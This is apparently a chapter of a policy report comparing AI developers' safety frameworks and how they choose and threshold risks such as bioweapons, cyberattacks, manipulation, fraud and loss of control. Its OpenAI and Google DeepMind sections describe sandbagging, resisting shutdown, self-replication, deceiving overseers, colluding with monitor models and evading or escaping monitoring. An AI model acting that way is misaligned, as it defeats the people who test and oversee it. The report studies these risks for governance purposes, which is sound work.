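Two developers can both cover biological weapons but focus on quite different people. G42's threshold covers a model that helps someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or that helps to design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. G42 also wants to develop measures for specialised biological design tools, which are not chatbots, though it admits that there is less research to build on.

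Microsoft's framework has four levels, which depend on whom a model helps and with what. At the medium level, the model gives some help to a person with doctoral-level training who wants to develop a known threat. At the high level, it gives such an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. At the critical level, it helps an expert with a highly dangerous new threat or makes a known one much easier for a person with little skill. High and critical models need further review and mitigations.

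Amazon's simpler framework sets a critical threshold for each of its three risks. The company will not release a model that crosses a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, sets a benchmark score above which it runs dangerous-capability tests, adds safeguards or halts development. Naver, the South Korean internet company, sorts its systems into three groups. It releases low-risk systems and monitors them. Where it has identified a risk, it either restricts the system to authorised users or withholds it until it has added safety measures, depending on the use. It doesn't deploy high-risk systems. But METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so outsiders would find it hard to predict which group a new model would fall into.

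xAI also relies on public benchmarks, and METR counts it among the nine developers with capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues are less impressed. They report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer publishes test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

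### Scams and lost skills in Meta's framework

Meta comes closer than the other eleven to two of the hazards that developers usually leave out. It includes a risk only if the risk passes four tests:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace how the harm would come about and can simulate at least one scenario along the way.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
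- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome as described with existing tools but without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to put them right.

Fraud existed before AI, but it passes the third test because Meta asks whether the outcome was already possible at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of person. Large-scale scams are therefore one of Meta's three cybersecurity outcomes. In its scenario, AI finds the victims, wins their trust over a long correspondence, and moves the money. Meta looks for abilities such as running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts at once. It studies current scams to find which steps limit criminals, tests whether a model could remove those limits, and sets thresholds accordingly. Meta tracks fraud under cybersecurity,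 while the report classes it with criminal content. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it probably knows more about scams than most developers. Its framework does not cover fake sexual images, which the report puts under the same hazard as fraud.

Meta's framework addresses human autonomy in a section on emerging outcomes, which describes how people might lose the ability to oversee AI. As organisations build AI into their operations and come to depend on it even for supervision, their staff lose skills. This can happen gradually, and effective intervention may become infeasible without anybody intending it. The clinicians whose tumour detection got worse after they had worked with AI are a small example of the same process.

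Meta sets no threshold for this risk because it considers the methods for evaluating it too immature. Meta worries that people will be unable to step in when an AI system malfunctions, while the International AI Safety Report also covers how relying on AI affects people's thinking and relationships, even if the system works perfectly.

Effects on jobs don't appear in Meta's framework, even as a subject for study. They would probably fail the fourth test, since employment tends to change over years and governments can do something about it. Meta acknowledges that gradual or partly repairable harms "remain serious", and leaves them to other safety processes. Its list of emerging outcomes includes two risks outside the report's eight hazards. One is radiological and nuclear weapons, for which Meta thinks access to materials is a stronger bottleneck than expert knowledge. The other is AI control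 of physical machinery, such as swarms of drones. Meta suggests it might rule out this danger if a model can't manage a simple task in simulation, such as landing a drone on a particular piece of furniture.

For loss of control, Meta asks whether two safeguards would fail, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that could follow. The safeguards are its ability to evaluate a model before release and its ability to monitor the model in operation. Testing starts with fairly simple tasks. One checkpoint is whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, which the leading agents of late 2026 can do. A model that passes any checkpoint goes on to harder tests, such as doing the research work of a senior engineer, or recognising that it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour without the monitors detecting it.

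Some of the numbers Meta gives are lenient. Its example standard for releasing a model with dangerous biological abilities requires safe responses to at least 80% of a set of hazardous requests, but to only 40% when the person asking uses typical techniques for getting around safeguards. A model could meet that standard and still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of such attacks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them where the risk is greater.

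The 2026 version of Meta's framework defines dangerous models more broadly than the previous version, but the consequences of meeting the definition are milder. The old definition covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The new one covers models that would substantially contribute to one, which should include more models. At the critical level, Meta used to promise to stop development, and it now promises to develop with mitigations. At the high level, it has replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". Meta promises to justify changes in a log at the end of the framework, but the log mostly lists them without giving reasons.

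### NVIDIA and Cohere name wider risks without thresholds

The chip maker NVIDIA also develops AI models, and its framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. Discrimination corresponds to bias, which the older reports listed but the 2026 report dropped.

NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five instead of setting capability thresholds. The score depends on the model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts, and it determines how much paperwork and approval the model needs. At levels one and two, engineers document the test results. At level three, they also document the measures they took to reduce risk and review them periodically. Level four requires a detailed assessment and approval from a business unit's leader, and at level five the approval must come from an independent committee,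 such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. METR found conditions for halting development in NVIDIA's framework but none for halting deployment. Discrimination can therefore come to the attention of senior people, but NVIDIA has not published a level of discrimination at which it would withhold a model.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, departs further from the usual list. One of its two headings is malicious use, with malware and child sexual exploitation as examples. The other is unintended harm in ordinary use, with insecure computer code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination as examples. A bank might use a model to help assess loan applications and find that it disadvantages one ethnic group. Insecure code and discriminatory outputs both come close to the report's group of malfunctions. No other developer covers anything in that group except loss of control.

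Cohere also explains why it leaves out some risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with the risk of models that replicate themselves or act autonomously, arguing that studies of these dangers are methodologically immature and often lack clear threat models. Cohere gives priority to harms that its customers could plausibly suffer now, while most other developers look for the worst thing that a future model might do.

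But Cohere doesn't track the risks it names. It rates the likelihood and severity of a harm in context, from low to very high, and adapts additional safeguards to the system and its use. A good argument for this is that the same model may be harmless in a translation tool and risky in a bank. The drawback is that no test result triggers a fixed response. Cohere is the only one of the twelve developers for which METR found neither conditions for halting deployment nor conditions for halting development.

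METR found no capability thresholds at three developers, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver. NVIDIA and Cohere are also the only developers that name discrimination. Among the developers with thresholds, Google DeepMind and Meta have gone furthest beyond weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, Google DeepMind by including manipulation and Meta by including scams.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

None of the twelve frameworks comes from a Chinese developer. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which updated the pledges in 2025. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models people use around the world, have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The best-known Chinese counterpart is a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute,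 wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

The Laboratory has applied the framework to a range of leading models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which presents a separate set of safety tests, lists the seven areas that the Laboratory assessed:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled autonomous AI research
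- self-replication
- collusion

The first three match hazards that the report places under malicious use, and the other four are aspects of loss of control. Most of the twelve developers divide loss of control less finely. None of the tests cover employment or people's autonomy.

A list of tests doesn't show whether the framework names systemic risks or sets thresholds for them, because developers sometimes name risks that they have no way to test, as Meta does with the loss of human skills. The overlap with the report doesn't show that the Laboratory drew on it either, since most of these areas also appear in American frameworks. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group for the 2026 report, so there is at least a personal connection.

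The plan for *ForesightSafety Bench* is broader and includes social and environmental safety, so some researchers are at least trying to build tests for subjects the developers' frameworks omit.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues judged the twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in a study first published in December 2025 and since revised. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

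Each score is one of seven values between 0% and 100%. A developer gets 10% for barely acknowledging a practice, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firmer wording scores higher, so "we will" gets more than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for identification, analysis and treatment, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%.

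The median score for identifying risks was 16%. A developer that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 47%. That figure combines scores of 63% for covering known risks, 10% for looking for unknown ones, and 49% for modelling how risks turn into harm. These are weighted 40%, 20% and 40%, so they contribute roughly 25, 2 and 20 points.

The middle part, finding new kinds of risk before release, is the weakest. No developer scored above 10% on it, because none described a process intended for that purpose. The frameworks therefore offer little assurance that anyone will look for a danger missing from the usual list.

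Under their criterion for covering known risks, Stelling and colleagues give further credit to a developer that cites the classifications or literature behind its choices, or otherwise shows that it hasn't missed risks that experts emphasise. A developer that cited the International AI Safety Report for this purpose should qualify, although the criterion doesn't mention the report. Its examples of suitable literature are three other works, including the AI risk repository, which covers Maham and Küspert's brief and therefore their systemic risks.

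The criterion then reduces this literature to four main risks for chatbots: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control, which includes autonomous AI research. It leaves out jobs, human autonomy, and discrimination. Google DeepMind, the only developer to cover all four risks, scored 75%, as did OpenAI, which divides the risk of autonomous AI into finer parts. NVIDIA scored 25% and Cohere 10%. A low score therefore means that a developer departs from SaferAI's list, which is closer to the developers' own lists than to the report's.

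The choice of risks also has little effect on the final score. Coverage counts for half of the part on known risks, which is 40% of a group that makes up a quarter of the total, so it determines 5% of the overall score. A developer that added labour-market disruption to its framework might lose points, because several other criteria depend on whether it has defined thresholds "for all risks". The overall ranking is therefore a poor measure of whether developers have taken up the report's categories.

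Only OpenAI, with 50%, and Anthropic and G42, with 25% each, scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out. Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored zero. Meta had published its tests for including a risk, but its earlier framework got 10% because it had not explained why particular risks failed them. So most developers' frameworks don't show whether the company considered the hazards from the report that it left out.

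Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They scored published promises, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company may score well even if it breaks its promises. They checked whether a developer had set a threshold, not whether the threshold was sensible. They also concede that reasonable people could disagree about the scores. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

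Some of the scores are also out of date, since they are based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's framework from before April 2026. G42, which SaferAI helped, came third overall with 24%. SaferAI discloses the connection and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

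## OpenAI: five tests for a tracked category

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria: the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

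OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria. Four of the five correspond to Meta's four tests, and OpenAI added the requirement that a risk be measurable. OpenAI also mentions Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports on capabilities and safeguards. It says its choice of risks is informed by the views of academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. It doesn't name the International AI Safety Report, whose 2025 edition had come out less than three months before.

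### What each criterion lets in and keeps out

A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm. OpenAI doesn't require a probability, so even an unlikely disaster can pass, but only if someone has worked out the danger in enough detail. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, because it considered the threat models too immature.

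OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if it can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Biological weapons meet this criterion because experts can write questions about each stage, from the first idea to the release. OpenAI had nuclear weapons on its tracked list in 2023 but removed them in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. A risk can therefore leave the list partly because it is hard to study, even if it could kill many people.

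The severity criterion requires at least one plausible threat model in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This excludes harms to individuals, such as a fake sexual image. OpenAI doesn't say whether the damage has to come from a single event, which matters for crimes like fraud, where many small losses could add up to a very large one.

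As in Meta's framework, a risk is "net new" if the same kind of person could not already cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. An old danger can count as net new if AI lets new people cause it. Governments have been able to make biological weapons for decades, for example, but the risk would be net new if AI let novices make them. An attack would not count if the same hackers could already have carried it out just as cheaply.

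A risk meets the last criterion if people feel the severe harm as soon as it happens, or if the harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid would meet the first condition. Slow harms that governments and companies can still respond to meet neither, which would probably exclude job losses here, as it would at Meta.

OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria generously to AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be several months in which OpenAI made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Faster research would cause harm only indirectly, through what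 later models did or because developers could no longer find and control new dangers in time, and OpenAI itself calls the consequences hard to predict. This causal pathway is looser than the one for biological weapons. Tracking self-improvement still makes sense, because a developer that waited for a clearer pathway might learn of the danger too late to act, but the same reasoning could apply to other risks that OpenAI left out.

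### Tracked Categories and Research Categories

OpenAI measures the capabilities in its Tracked Categories for every release that the framework covers. The 2025 framework also introduced Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI sets no High or Critical thresholds for these, but it promises to develop threat models and better tests for them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

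There are five Research Categories:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests than under real conditions, for example by hiding an ability.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving people, colluding with the models that monitor it, or sabotaging the code that restrains it.
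- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone to create such a threat.

Some of these capabilities are on the list because OpenAI can't yet measure them rigorously. Others may do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against other risks. For example, a model that sandbagged by hiding its knowledge of biology would make the biology tests worthless. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

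The first four categories are all aspects of what the International AI Safety Report calls loss of control. OpenAI therefore covers much more of that hazard than its one Tracked Category on the subject suggests, but it has only promised to study most of it and has not promised to withhold a model because of it. The two lists are also not entirely separate. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI's "potential response" is to require a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour if the model has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the Research Categories but could not tell whether or when OpenAI would measure them.

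### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy in the beta version of the framework, published that December. It described the list as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and said the list was almost certainly incomplete.

The beta had four levels of persuasion, which depended on what kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost:

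| Level | What the model's content could match | OpenAI's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | An opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | A significant aid to scams, biased journalism and election campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
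| Critical | Nothing human: it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Under the beta's rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or below. OpenAI could not have released a model that could dramatically affect a national election until it had brought the model's score down.

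The April 2025 version removed persuasion altogether. OpenAI said this was because many of the challenges persuasion poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and because persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. It doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but the same sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main obstacle. Propaganda that tips an election may do great damage, but that damage is hard to measure in deaths or financial losses.

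OpenAI moved its work on persuasion out of its safety framework. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. Its policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate covert influence operations that use its products. OpenAI also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of images and other content, and it supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. These measures set rules or catch abuse after a release. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess before release whether a model could persuade or manipulate people.

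The beta counted tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as part of persuasion. In 2025 OpenAI moved deception into undermining safeguards and social engineering into long-range autonomy, both of which are Research Categories. It therefore still studies whether a model might deceive its overseers or trick someone into giving it access, but it no longer treats a model's power to change what the public believes as a frontier risk in its own right.

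The 2025 version also dropped the beta's process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet thought of. Stein-Perlman welcomed this because he thought the process had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. If he is right, dropping it changed little in practice, but it was the only part of the framework designed to add hazards from outside the usual list.

### The dispute over the criteria

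OpenAI argues that a high bar directs attention to the worst risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the five criteria as a way to pick out capabilities that OpenAI needs to prepare for. The company says its other safety measures deal with many harms below the bar.

The need to prepare in advance makes most sense alongside OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which is to release models in steps so that it can learn from how people use them and society has time to adapt. That works for harms that appear gradually and can be repaired. OpenAI can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users too much, but nobody can learn from a first engineered epidemic in the same way. The "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion separates the harms for which trial and error is acceptable from those for which it isn't, and this is probably the best argument for the whole scheme. The argument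 is weaker for slow harms that become hard to reverse before anyone has measured them.

Most of the criticism in 2025 concerned persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people under authoritarian rule. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems come close to posing it.

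Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, made a more precise objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society should handle many aspects of persuasion, and that other parts of OpenAI could deal with the medium level. But he thought society could not cope with a model at the beta's critical level, even if people had known about it and tried to prepare. He also argued that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

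OpenAI would find it hard to answer that objection by arguing that the harm is not severe enough. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest could presumably persuade the staff of a power station or a weapons laboratory. If such a model is possible, its potential for severe harm is at least as clear as that of faster AI research. OpenAI tracks fully automated AI research, which was still some way off in April 2025, so it would also find it hard to exclude persuasion because no such model is expected soon.

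A better defence for OpenAI is that persuasion is hard to measure. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or hacking. He thought it reasonable to deal with it through the terms of service. The 2026 International AI Safety Report partly supports him, since most of its evidence on manipulation comes from the laboratory, and laboratory tests may not "closely track" the severe harm as the criterion requires. But under OpenAI's own rules, a capability that could contribute to severe harm and is hard to measure belongs among the Research Categories, and OpenAI did not put persuasion there.

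Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal. He worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about their ability to change people's views, which OpenAI's old category had emphasised. He was more critical of how OpenAI handles risks that meet the five criteria. In biology, for example, he found it unclear whether a model reaches High if it enables one novice in ten thousand to create a threat, or only if it enables all of them. He also thought that a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk gave almost no indication of how safe a model must be.

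### How manipulation came back

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for EU and California law and published in May 2026, brought persuasion back under the name of harmful manipulation. It covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out the same four, so OpenAI probably added manipulation to match the code, not because it changed its mind about the five criteria. The Preparedness Framework still omits persuasion.

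OpenAI uses "systemic" in this document for both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. None of the four categories concerns jobs or human autonomy.

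To identify such risks, OpenAI uses almost the same process as in 2025. It combines its own research with advice from academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and governments, and the main addition to the list is the European Commission. OpenAI also names several outside influences on its approach to reducing risk:

- ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI
- the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency
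- frontier safety laws
- METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies
- industry best practices

OpenAI's framework doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI says it uses literature reviews and external research, so its staff may have read the report.

Three of the four risks have tiers that serve as thresholds. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the two upper tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For loss of control, OpenAI wrote new tiers. A model reaches the second if its work is broadly equivalent to an expert's on complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. It reaches the third if it surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitors can't rule out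 that it has escaped human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, but they set levels for abilities that OpenAI only commits to studying in the Preparedness Framework.

Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory because manipulation is new as a systemic risk area, and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

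That is an odd explanation from a company that had published four levels of persuasion in 2023. OpenAI said then that its thresholds were speculative, and it may have since learned that they did not work, but it has not publicly explained what went wrong. Manipulation is therefore back on a list of risks but is not a tracked category. If a new model proved far more persuasive than any person, neither document sets a point at which OpenAI would have to hold it back.

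The legal document extends OpenAI's coverage to somewhat more of the 2026 report's hazards, since it treats loss of control more fully and at least names manipulation. OpenAI still covers none of the report's systemic risks.

### OpenAI's own three groups of risks

OpenAI does acknowledge risks to society as a whole elsewhere. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI statement that the April 2025 framework links to, sorts the ways AI could go wrong into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. These groups look much like the report's malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

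Despite the resemblance, OpenAI didn't necessarily take them from the report. Its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned of misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit and five months before Maham and Küspert's similar scheme. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans.

The groups also differ in content. OpenAI's misuse group includes scams, as the report's does, but also censorship and surveillance, which have no section in the 2026 report. Its misaligned AI group covers systems that act against people's values, instructions or intentions, for example by influencing people to do things they otherwise would not or by undermining human control. The report's malfunctions group also includes unreliability, of which OpenAI gives no example.

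Societal disruption is the vaguest of OpenAI's groups. It covers social tensions, inequality, and shifts in dominant values and norms, which are close to the homogenisation that Maham and Küspert described. OpenAI also fears that authoritarian states will pull ahead of democracies if they use AGI more effectively. The report's two systemic hazards are more specific, and OpenAI does not mention jobs or the loss of human skills.

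OpenAI's Tracked Categories come from the first two groups. Weapons and hacking are mostly misuse risks, and self-improvement bears on human control. No societal disruption risk has become a Tracked or Research Category. OpenAI says that some disruption may be unavoidable, that societies must decide democratically on the trade-offs, and that many solutions will need complex coordination. It gave much the same reason for removing persuasion. Its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) likewise lists the workforce and economic transition, along with deepfakes, as subjects for government policy.

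Mowshowitz disputes the outlook behind the statement. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he reads OpenAI as treating AI as a mere tool that will affect society much as earlier technologies did. He thinks this view is reasonable for governing today's assistants but nonsense in the long term, because sufficiently capable AIs may not remain tools. In his view, societal disruption and loss of control could be much harder to separate than OpenAI's groups suggest.

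### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's closest match to the report's section on human autonomy is a set of tests for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot that crowds out a person's relationships or other parts of life. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add these tests, which are separate from the Preparedness Framework, to its standard safety testing for new models. When it explained in April 2025 why it was dropping persuasion, it had said it would keep studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

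Emotional reliance would probably not meet all five criteria. It develops over weeks or months, people can often recover from it, and few cases would come close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Because the framework doesn't cover emotional reliance, a bad result on a test for it does not trigger the framework's rules on releasing a model.

The tests also cover only part of the hazard the report describes, and leave out the loss of skills. A test of a chatbot's replies can show whether it encourages a lonely user to stay in touch with friends, but finding out whether a year of conversations leaves that user lonelier would take a long study of people. Even so, OpenAI does test its models for something close to one of the report's systemic risks, which a reader of its frameworks would not expect.

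### Which versions apply in late 2026

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force in early December 2026, together with the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but it rated Astra Critical under the existing version and released the model to the public two days later, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

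Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported the rewrite on 18 August and attributed it to OpenAI's models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it thinks developers should document before continuing a major training run. OpenAI does not appear to have released a replacement for the Preparedness Framework since.

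OpenAI's stated plans for the revision cover how it controls its models, not which risks it tracks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it wants to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to account for what future models will be able to do. It doesn't mention persuasion, employment or human autonomy.

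## Google DeepMind: structural risks named and set aside

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has written more openly than OpenAI about the risks it leaves out. In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", but they don't set an exact threshold and think society should decide the borderline cases.

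### Four areas of risk, two of them in scope

Shah and colleagues group the ways AI could cause harm by what would prevent them. Stopping a malicious user takes different measures from stopping an AI system that works against its developer, so they treat the two separately.

| Area | What happens | Example | Closest match in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | AI helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure | Malicious use |
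| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend | AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Malfunctions, especially active loss of control |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance | Malfunctions, especially unreliability |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact in a harmful way, with no single one at fault | AI takes over more and more political and economic responsibilities | Systemic risks, and passive loss of control |

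The malfunctions the report lists fall into two of these areas, depending on what the AI system knew. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because it misread a chart, that is a mistake, but recommending the same dose despite knowing the right one is misalignment.

The paper defines a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Shah and colleagues later add that no human or AI intends the harm, and that its cause lasts long enough that people could in principle counteract it.

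The report defines systemic risks by how widely society uses AI, but many of its examples are similar to the structural risks that Shah and colleagues name. They mention AI companions that distract people from real relationships, which the report covers under human autonomy. They also list growing inequality and a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work, but not unemployment. The 2026 report has no section on some of their other examples, such as surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent, or the possibility that everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions.

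The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They give different reasons for leaving out structural risks:

- The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach.
- Developers would find these risks much harder to address, because solutions often require new norms or institutions.
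- People may disagree about what would count as a solution, so the question may need a wider political discussion.

The Google DeepMind researchers did not overlook structural risks. One of the paper's co-authors, Allan Dafoe, had helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019. The researchers call governance at least as important as the technical work they describe, and they expect better alignment techniques to help a little with structural risks. For example, if developers could train a model to follow any specification, governments could regulate models with rules that are hard to state precisely.

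Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, the paper also cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, for the idea of the evidence dilemma. The paper divides risks into four areas based on the researchers' own question about which defences would work.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework chooses its risks

Google carries out the misuse part of this plan through its safety framework, which has gone through four versions since May 2024. Google published version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. It was still the latest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

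Google identifies risks using its own lists, its staff's expertise and outside research, and then judges which could be severe. It has settled on four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment. It says it keeps looking for others. A footnote lists documents that informed its approach, including publications by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK government, but the framework never mentions the International AI Safety Report.

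Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Google doesn't publish criteria that a risk must meet to be included. It also doesn't say how many deaths or how much damage would make a harm severe. Outsiders therefore can't check why manipulation got its own area and large-scale fraud, for example, did not. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, similarly argues that the framework as a whole relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

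For each area, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets a Critical Capability Level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below this level, to identify models that might reach it before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the critical level, Google will not release it widely until an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

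Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. (Google uses "tracked" only for this lower tier, but risks with critical levels are also tracked categories in the sense used for other developers.) There are two so far. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the second if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

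The second level is almost word for word the same as one in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). There it was an illustrative critical level, and Google had no rules for deciding whether a model that reached it was acceptable. Version 3.1 puts it in the lower tier and adds such rules. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of version 3.0's higher level, which was for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their written reasoning.

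Google has not set a lower level for manipulation, but says it may add levels for more risks. Manipulation seems a natural candidate because many of its effects on people would be significant but not catastrophic.

### The threshold for harmful manipulation

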